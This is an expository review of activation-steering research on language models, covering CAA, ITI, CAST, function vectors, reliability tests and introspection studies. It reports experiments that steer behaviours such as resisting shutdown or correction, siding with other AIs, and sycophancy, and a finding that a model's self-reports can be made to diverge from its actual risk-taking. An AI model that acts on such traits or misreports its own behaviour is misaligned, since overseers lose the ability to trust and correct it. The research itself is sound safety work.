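A single pair of prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The method, CAA, became a standard form of steering, and later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al. (2024). CAA grew out of *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a 2023 forum post describing a vector made from questions designed to reveal sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

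Each contrast pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answers attached. One question, for example, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The researchers run the model on the question followed by "(A" and again on the question followed by "(B", and save the activation at the letter. The steering vector is the mean difference:

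v = average over all questions of [h at the letter that shows the behaviour − h at the other letter]

The two texts differ by one token, so subtracting their activations captures little besides the behaviour. The difference between the letters themselves averages out if A is the matching answer about as often as B. When Llama 2 continues writing after a letter, it usually justifies that answer, so the activation at the letter has to contain some preparation for the explanation.

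The researchers steered the model by adding αv at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt, including the tokens the model generated, whereas ActAdd changes only the first few positions of the prompt. The best layer was 13 in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Vectors from layer 13 also worked at other layers, up to about layer 17, and vectors from the original Llama 2 worked in the chat version.

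Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours. They made each vector using between 290 and 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others, at strengths of −1, 0 and +1. The multiple-choice scores below are the average probability that the 7-billion-parameter chat model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. For the open-ended scores, the researchers removed the answer options and GPT-4 rated the replies from 0 to 10.

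| Behaviour | Multiple choice, −1 | 0 | +1 | Open-ended, −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
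| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The paper labels the fifth behaviour "survival instinct", but a high score means that the model accepts being switched off.

Subtracting the vector lowered all seven multiple-choice scores, and adding it raised five. Much of this carried over to open-ended answers, which is more impressive because the vectors were made using only the letters A and B. But the two kinds of test sometimes gave different results. Steering easily controlled refusal on multiple-choice questions but barely changed it in open-ended answers. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model less likely to choose the sycophantic option but slightly more sycophantic in open-ended answers. In open-ended answers, the model also sided with other AIs more often whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector.

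### Combining vectors with system prompts

Llama 2 Chat, unlike GPT-2-XL, had been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers could compare steering with telling the model what to do. They wrote short system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message, to encourage or discourage each behaviour in the 13-billion-parameter model. For accepting correction, the multiple-choice score was 0.57 with neither method, 0.79 with the encouraging prompt, 0.83 with the vector, and 0.93 with both.

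Adding the vector on top of an encouraging prompt raised the score for five of the seven behaviours and lowered it for sycophancy and refusal. The prompt alone scored higher than the vector alone for three behaviours and lower for four. The prompts were not very strong. The one for sycophancy, "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good", does not explicitly ask the model to endorse false beliefs. Panickssery and colleagues tried several versions and acknowledge that better prompts might have achieved more.

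The researchers also measured general knowledge with 570 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, cut down to two options each. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With the various vectors, this ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The researchers conclude that steering has no significant effect on MMLU. However, guessing between two options would give about 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the margin above guessing. The largest drops came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which is the direction most people would want to use. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62.

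### The dispute over fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model on the same questions used for CAA, training it to pick one answer or the other, and then gave it open-ended questions. Fine-tuning alone increased five of the seven behaviours by more than the vector alone did. Accepting shutdown, for example, scored 8.86 with fine-tuning and 5.66 with the vector. For accepting correction, hallucination and immediate rewards, using both methods had a larger effect than fine-tuning alone, whether the aim was to increase or decrease the behaviour.

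The paper presents sycophancy as a case in which the effect of the vector carried over from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, whereas the effect of fine-tuning did not. But the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the multiple-choice test questions, so it had not learned the behaviour that was supposed to carry over. The researchers note that they had not optimised the training settings.

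By then, people had been debating this comparison for some time. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a follow-up post from 2023, applied an early sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B Chat. In the comments, Alex Turner, the first author of the ActAdd paper, wrote that the vector seemed to reduce sycophancy further than Meta's fine-tuning had. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that this was a fair test of fine-tuning. He guessed that Meta had not tried to train against such obvious sycophancy, and that doing so would eliminate it.

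The reply came in January 2024 from Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, a post that Turner wrote for the group. They used the same questions for both methods and fine-tuned only layer 15, where they also added the vector. This time the fine-tuned models got over 95% of the multiple-choice test questions right. Turner then gave the share of open-ended answers that Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, judged to be sycophantic:

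| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to be sycophantic | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned not to be sycophantic | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Turner concluded that activation addition beats fine-tuning on the same amount of data. The table supports this for increasing sycophancy, where the vector added 14 percentage points and fine-tuning added 4.5. Together they added 24.5, more than the sum of their separate effects. For reducing sycophancy, fine-tuning cut the rate from 8% to 2%, the vector cut it to 1%, and the two together cut it to 2%.

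Commenters pointed out that the original disagreement had been about reducing sycophancy, and that fine-tuning had done this as Greenblatt expected. Turner replied that the prediction had been about combined benefits, and that both methods had brought sycophancy so close to zero that no further benefit could show up. He offered to repeat the experiment with harder questions. Harder questions would not address Greenblatt's other objection, that training a model to choose between A and B is an odd way to change how it writes, and that training more directly on written answers would probably work better.

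Turner also gave a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Once fine-tuning has pushed the probability of the desired letter close to 1, further training on that example changes the model very little. The activations after A and after B still differ at that point, so subtracting them can still extract useful information. This explains why the two methods might complement each other, but it doesn't show that the vector is better. One commenter suggested that giving more weight to the less likely answers during fine-tuning might capture much of the same benefit.

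Based on the table, CAA can increase sycophancy with little compute, but it is no better than fine-tuning at removing it. The post also expressed hope that activation addition would work as well on the most advanced models. In a later copy, Alex Turner added a note under that passage saying he had been wrong.

### Choosing the settings and averaging the results

Neither method includes a rule for choosing the layer or the strength. Turner and colleagues usually tried strengths between 3 and 20 and layers between 6 and 24, and kept what worked. They found that good settings were fairly stable from one use to the next. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and picked the one with the largest effect on their test questions. They reported results on questions from the same set, so the effects are probably somewhat overstated. They also limited the range of strengths after reading outputs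 and finding that the text got worse at higher values. A person had to find a usable range for each model, and the same strength then applied to every prompt, whether or not the output needed correcting.

Most of the scores are averages, which can hide failures on individual prompts. For example, adding the vector for accepting shutdown raised the average probability from 0.34 to 0.62, but the probability may have fallen on some of the 50 questions.

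The choice of questions can also hide failures. A sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong gives a high score even to a model that disagrees with everything. In 2026, *Playing Devil's Advocate* compared CAA with vectors for sceptical personas, which other researchers had made for role-playing. CAA reduced sycophancy more, but unlike the persona vectors, it did not maintain accuracy when the user was right.

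Seven behaviours are also a small sample. Most of the questions came from a single collection about AI risk, and GPT-4 wrote those on hallucination and refusal. All of them had two opposite answers, a format that doesn't fit many things people want from a model, such as following a rule only when it applies.

### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader programme in *Representation Engineering*, with steering as one half. In what they called a top-down approach, researchers start from a concept such as honesty or power-seeking and look for the pattern of activations that goes with it, rather than explaining a model neuron by neuron. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into two steps, reading and control.

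In the reading step, researchers record the model's activations on contrasting inputs, such as prompts to produce the same kind of statement honestly and dishonestly. They then extract a direction for the concept. This can be the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of input, or it can come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of activations varies most. PCA does not require labels for which text in a pair is honest, but someone must then check which end of the line means "honest". The two methods often give similar directions.

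A reading direction v can serve as a simple detector without a trained classifier, because the dot product h·v gives each token's activation h a score. Panickssery and colleagues found that CAA vectors can do this too. In a reply to a request for help breaking into a friend's Instagram account, the words "I cannot help" had positive dot products with the refusal vector, while the words describing the break-in had negative ones.

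The control step changes the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction, or through other edits. Turner summarises an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which subtracting a direction for memorisation reduced the recitation of famous quotations from 89% to 37%. Performance on a set of historical questions stayed the same, so the model had not simply lost its knowledge.

Using the same direction for detection and steering tests whether the model relies on it, which detection alone cannot do. Inference-Time Intervention, another method from 2023, also combined detection with steering, but trained probes to choose where to intervene.

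### Function vectors and task vectors

The vectors described so far push a model towards a trait, a topic or a tone. Two groups found at about the same time that a vector can also encode a task. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", a capable model answers "short" without being told to give opposites and without any change to its weights.

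Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued that the model compresses the examples in a prompt into a single vector and applies that vector to the last item. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) uses their definition and describes the procedure for a toy task, copying the first of two items, as in "5 @ 8 = 5". The researchers prepared 100 prompts with 60 examples each and collected the activation at the final "=" sign. They then gave the model a new problem with no examples and replaced the activation at its "=" sign with the task vector. They repeated this for 100 new problems at each layer to find where the replacement worked best.

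This method replaces activations rather than adding to them, and it needs no contrasting texts. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if the model does nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither. The vector cannot contain the answer to the new problem, because the researchers collected the vector before the model saw that problem.

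In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the model that carry information about the task. They used causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had applied to gender bias in 2020, and found that a small number of attention heads carry most of this information. They built a function vector from the outputs of those heads. Adding it to the residual stream in the middle layers made models perform the task on inputs without examples, and even in ordinary prose unlike the original prompts.

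They also tested whether a function vector only encodes what kind of word should come next. For example, a vector for opposites might simply make adjectives more likely. The vectors often did contain this information, but a vector rebuilt from it alone did not reproduce the original vector's effect. Adding two function vectors sometimes made the model perform a task that combined the two.

A function vector can make a model find opposites, but Turner and colleagues could not use a vector to install their rule about geese. One difference is that a function vector comes from a prompt in which the model is already performing the task, and it triggers the same computation elsewhere. The goose vector came from a sentence that described a rule, and there is no sign that GPT-2-XL could follow the rule even when it was in the prompt.

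How the model forms these vectors is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, so it would work rather like one condensed example. Most tasks in this research have a single short answer, such as an antonym, which makes success easy to measure. Traits such as honesty have no such answer to check, so experiments on them have to rely on multiple-choice questions or another model's judgement.

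## Tests of how reliable steering vectors are

The studies that popularised steering vectors mostly reported averages, which can rise even if the behaviour becomes less likely on many inputs. Starting in 2024, several groups tested the vectors one input at a time, on dozens of behaviours and on model families the original studies had not covered. They found that steering usually works on average but often fails on particular inputs, behaviours and models.

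### How the tests measure steering

Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. The tests take the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

If m is 0, the two answers are equally likely. If m is 1, the matching answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

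Researchers measure a steering vector's effect on an input by how much it changes m. Some compare m with and without the vector at a single strength. Others measure m at several strengths, fit a straight line to m against strength and call its slope steerability.

Inputs with a negative effect are called anti-steerable, because adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely. This may not change the model's answer. For example, if m falls from 5 to 4, the model will almost certainly still choose the matching answer.

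To measure transfer, researchers make a vector with one kind of prompt and test it on another. They divide its slope by the slope of a vector made with that second kind. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as the one made for those prompts.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They applied Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) to 40 datasets, while the original CAA paper covered seven behaviours. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions for each trait. A typical question contains a statement, such as one in favour of working in secret, and the model being tested answers whether it would say it. The traits included political and religious views, personality, and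 attitudes to being modified or shut down.

The researchers used 40% of each dataset to make the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

In every dataset, the effects varied widely between questions, and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector moved the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. For some behaviours, such as accepting a harmless change of goal, most effects were close to the median. For others, such as preferring immediate rewards, the effects formed two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster was below zero. The researchers repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets with the worst results and found almost the same layers, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures.

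The format of the questions explains part of the variation between them. Tan and colleagues made A and B the matching answer equally often, but the resulting vector's effect still depended on the letter. In the dataset about harmless changes of goal, the vector worked better when the matching answer was B, and in one about self-awareness, it worked better when the answer was A. Vectors also tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". These differences explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

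To test whether the vectors transferred to new prompts, Tan and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message telling the model that it had the trait, or that it lacked it. Steering generally worked well on the same datasets with the new prompts as with the original ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But the effects were smaller on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the added sentence had changed the model's unsteered answers a lot. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

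Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each dataset combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions about it, so we can't tell from this result whether a dataset is hard to steer because of the behaviour itself or because the questions are poor examples of it.

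In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better prompts would make steering vectors more reliable. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of these binary-choice datasets, with 250 questions to make each vector and 500 to test it. They made vectors from seven types of prompt, which combined up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

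All seven types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But each also moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and still be about equally reliable.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares vectors made from different prompt types. These vectors usually succeeded on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8. The correlations between their effects on individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. One vector may therefore steer the model correctly on a question where another vector for the same behaviour steers it the wrong way.

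### Multiple-choice success and written answers

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should test steering on the kind of text they want to change. In one example, they steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept correction and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. It agreed when the prompt included the options A and B, but when the prompt had no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

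They also warned against judging an intervention by one sampled reply. In another test, they steered the model to prefer immediate rewards and asked it to continue a sentence that began "As a farsighted individual" and offered a choice between a new car now and a better one next year. The steered model chose to wait, which looked like a failure, but the word "immediate" was as likely as the word it chose, at 39% each. Without steering, the probability of "immediate" was at most 0.4%.

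Their own test used 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one reply that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. The researchers measured how much steering changed the log-probability of each reply, after rescaling the values to make behaviours comparable. The table shows the average change for the quarter of replies on which the unsteered model performed worst, meaning the least likely matching replies and the most likely opposing ones. Positive numbers are changes in the intended direction, so in the last column they mean that the opposing replies became less likely.

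| Method and aim | Matching replies | Opposing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, more truthful | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, accepting correction | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, preferring immediate rewards | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The last two vectors made the opposing replies less likely, but they also made the matching ones slightly less likely. A test that measured only the gap between matching and opposing replies would have counted this as a success.

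Inference-Time Intervention, which uses trained probes to choose attention heads, did better on truthfulness than the CAA vector. This favours the learned method, but the comparison covers only one behaviour in one model. The two methods also change different parts of the model, so the probes may not explain the difference.

Panickssery and colleagues had reported that their vector for accepting correction did work in open-ended answers. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies written by the steered model, whereas Pres and colleagues measured the probability of replies written by GPT-4, which Llama 2 might never produce. Pres and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

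### Function and task vectors on other models

Function vectors and task vectors are meant to make a model perform a task, such as finding antonyms, without any examples in the prompt. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works beyond the few models in the original studies. The tests covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and 11 tasks involving grammar, facts and translation.

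For each combination of model and task, they measured the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. Then they removed the examples, added the vector and measured how much of that accuracy it recovered. The table shows the share of combinations in which the vector recovered at least the given fraction of that accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
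| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The researchers tried every layer and counted the best result, which favors the methods. Even so, function vectors with the best settings recovered 90% of the accuracy in only about half of the combinations.

The search also cast doubt on the idea that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. In GPT-J, one of the models in the original study, performance stopped improving once the function vector included about 10 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, a function vector for naming capital cities did not work until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Translation from English into other languages also needed more heads than most tasks.

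Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors worked better on average in models with additional training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, although task vectors worked worse in them. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between these results and the number of layers, the type of attention or other design choices. Anyone using these vectors in a new model therefore has to test them there.

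### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested for unintended effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. The study used directions from a sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic calls features, rather than mean-difference vectors. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics and added each at strengths from −20 to 20.

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, or PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. The same limits held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. These limits depend on how Anthropic scales its features, so they do not carry over to other methods.

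Side effects occurred even within this range. One feature was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

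These surprises arise partly because a feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, and those texts may not reliably predict what happens when someone increases it. Increasing a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias could make a model avoid bias or mention gender more often, and researchers can find out which only by steering with it.

Other features were more useful. Increasing a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. A feature for neutrality also reduced all nine kinds of bias, but may have slightly lowered accuracy.

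The researchers tested only 29 of millions of features and estimated each probability from 10 samples. In a preliminary test, changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, so these side effects may not be specific to changing activations. The researchers did not compare features with mean-difference vectors, a comparison that the AXBENCH benchmark made later.

Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports using sparse autoencoder features to change when Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused requests. Steering made the model refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores.

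### Questionnaire answers and actual choices

Many of the datasets in these tests ask a model to describe itself, for example by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vector that changes these self-descriptions also changes what the model does.

They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology, in which a player earns more by turning over cards or pumping up a balloon but risks a loss by going too far. They measured self-description with a questionnaire about risky activities and a general personality questionnaire. In both the games and the questionnaires, they added each vector at the same layers and relative strength.

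The researchers made the vectors in nine ways, which fall into the four groups in the table. For comparison, they also added random vectors. The numbers are median effects, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. They counted an effect as real only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
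|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the last two groups had a real effect on questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but on choices in none of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices affected behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on questionnaire answers. Increasing the steering strength did not remove the difference.

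Only the instructions affected both, but they contained phrases such as "as many cards as possible", so their vectors might simply have made the model prefer larger numbers. After the researchers removed 12 directions for such cues, including quantities and task wording, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Even these kept just 7% of their effect in the other game.

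The researchers then combined a vector that affected choices with one that affected questionnaire answers. The combination moved choices and answers in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, choices and answers moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks.

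The study covers only one trait and single decisions, and its results could differ for longer tasks. But it gives a good reason not to treat success on questions about a model's personality as evidence that steering has changed how the model behaves. This caution applies to much of the evidence from Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues.

### Whether models notice an added vector

A steered model might also detect that something has changed, which could affect its answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that researchers might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. In one trial, Lindsey added a vector made from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

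Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and identified the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, none of the standard production models reported detecting one. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented other details in their replies, such as how the thought felt. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many prompts.

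One objection is that a strong vector might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The forum post *Introspection or entropy* tests this by comparing the vector's effect on the question about inserted thoughts with its effect on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not show genuine introspection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the opposite for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose answers to unrelated questions shifted less. The model denied noticing anything in its written answers, but its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

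A comment on another post, *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, suggests a test in which the researcher adds the vector to one of five sentences and asks the model which one. A general tendency to say "yes" would not help the model find the right sentence. The commenter reports that larger models did better on this test.

### Predicting which behaviours will steer well

These failures are more common on some datasets than on others. In Braun's thesis, vectors for the six most steerable datasets raised m by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, depending on the prompt type, and moved 9.5% to 22.5% of questions the wrong way. Vectors for the six least steerable datasets moved about half the questions the wrong way, and with some prompt types they lowered m on average. Someone who could tell in advance which datasets are steerable could avoid many of these failures.

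Braun and colleagues found two signs of how well steering will work in the activations used to make the vectors. One is agreement among the contrast pairs, measured by the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. In datasets where steering worked well, most differences pointed in roughly the same direction as the vector, while in datasets where it worked badly, many were almost at right angles to it. Higher agreement predicted both larger effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

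The other sign is how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from activations without it. The researchers measured each activation's position along the vector and calculated

d′ = distance between the two group averages / typical spread within a group

d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their spread. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and the groups hardly overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and they overlap a lot. Steering worked better on datasets with a higher d′.

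Part of the link with effect size may be simple arithmetic. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel out, so their average is a shorter vector, and adding a shorter vector at the same strength makes a smaller change. The shorter length cannot explain why so many questions in some datasets move the wrong way.

Making the differences agree more does not seem to improve steering. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the differences much more consistent. With some prompt types, vectors from 10 pairs were almost identical to those from 500, whereas the standard prompts needed about 150 pairs to get close. But these vectors were no more reliable, so low agreement may be a sign that a behaviour is hard to steer rather than the cause.

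Braun also measured separation along directions from two trained linear classifiers. For datasets where steering worked badly, the groups overlapped along the steering vector but hardly at all along the classifiers' directions. This is weak evidence that a classifier would provide a better steering vector, because Braun trained and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with that many, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 examples into two groups, even if the labels are random.

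Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance of activations with the behaviour + total variance of those without it)

The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 across all models, datasets and layers. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models, and was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Agreement among the contrast pairs predicted steerability almost as well. A correlation of 0.76 means that the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability.

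To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The closer the steering vector was to that direction, the higher the ratio tended to be (rank correlation 0.91). The ratio was only weakly related to other properties, such as how many unrelated features were active. This supports the idea that steering fails when the average misses the true direction, although geometric theories offer other explanations. The study covers only CAA and multiple-choice questions, and its evidence from real models is correlational.

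These checks take little extra work because they use activations that the researcher has already collected to make the vector, so they can rule out a bad vector before anyone tests it. Careful tuning can also help. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues made eight vectors for different kinds of social bias and tuned each one on BBQ. The vectors improved results on BBQ by 12.8% on average and did better than prompting. The improvement was 8.3% on a second test of bias, but only 1% on a third.

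These checks can't predict which inputs steering will fail on, because each gives one number for a whole dataset. Even in the most steerable datasets, steering moved the model's answers to some questions in the wrong direction. Predicting individual failures requires information about the input or the steered response, as used by the trained predictor in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*

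## Learned classifiers that decide where, when and how strongly to intervene

A fixed steering vector pushes every input by the same amount, including inputs that need no change and inputs that it moves the wrong way. Adding a detector is one way to avoid this. In early work by Giulianelli and colleagues and in PPLM, a classifier's gradient determined each change. Most later methods skip the gradient calculation and use a ready-made vector. They use the detector for one decision: where to add the vector, when to add it, how strongly, or whether steering is likely to work.

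### Where to intervene

A model can give a false answer even when its activations distinguish true answers from false ones. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found that a probe on LLaMA-7B judged answers to TruthfulQA questions about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered them. The paper's method, ITI, is meant to close this gap by changing only the attention heads whose outputs carry the most information about truth.

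They turned the benchmark's 817 questions into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a separate probe on the head's output x at the last token. Many of these probes did no better than guessing on pairs they had not seen, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers kept the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48 of them, and shifted their outputs at every token of the answer:

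x → x + ασu

Here u is a direction of length 1 that points towards truthful answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the steering strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves by 3 along u. The shift is the same for every answer, so it can be built into the model's bias terms. ITI therefore uses its probes only during set-up and doesn't check whether a particular answer needs correcting.

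The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get full marks by always replying "I have no comment". Stronger steering makes that reply more common. ITI raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave several methods the same 5% of the questions to learn from. ITI raised the score of the original LLaMA-7B from 30.5% to 43.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 36.1%. Putting the questions in the prompt as worked examples gave 49.5%, and adding ITI to that prompt gave 51.4%.

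The researchers also compared different directions u, with the best strength for each:

| Direction | True × informative |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Mean difference | 42.3% |

ITI normally uses the mean difference as its steering vector because it worked clearly better than the probe's own weights in this experiment. The probes were still useful for choosing which heads to shift, since shifting all of them gave only 35.4%.

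ITI also helped a little on other question sets. With no further tuning, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (questions from Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

### When to intervene, judging by the prompt

Adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore used two vectors. The behaviour vector v makes the model refuse, and the condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as a harmful request. Their method, CAST, adds v only if the activation h is similar enough to its own projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c:

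h → h + αv if similarity(h, projection of h onto c) > θ, and h → h otherwise

The similarity is the cosine similarity, and θ is the threshold. Suppose c = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), α = 2 and θ = 0.5. For a prompt with h = (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the gate opens and the activation becomes (3, 6). For a prompt with h = (5, 12), the similarity is 5/13, or about 0.38, so the activation does not change. An activation of (−3, 4) would also score 0.6, because the similarity does not depend on which way along c the activation points.

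CAST checks this only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate opens, CAST adds v at every token of the reply.

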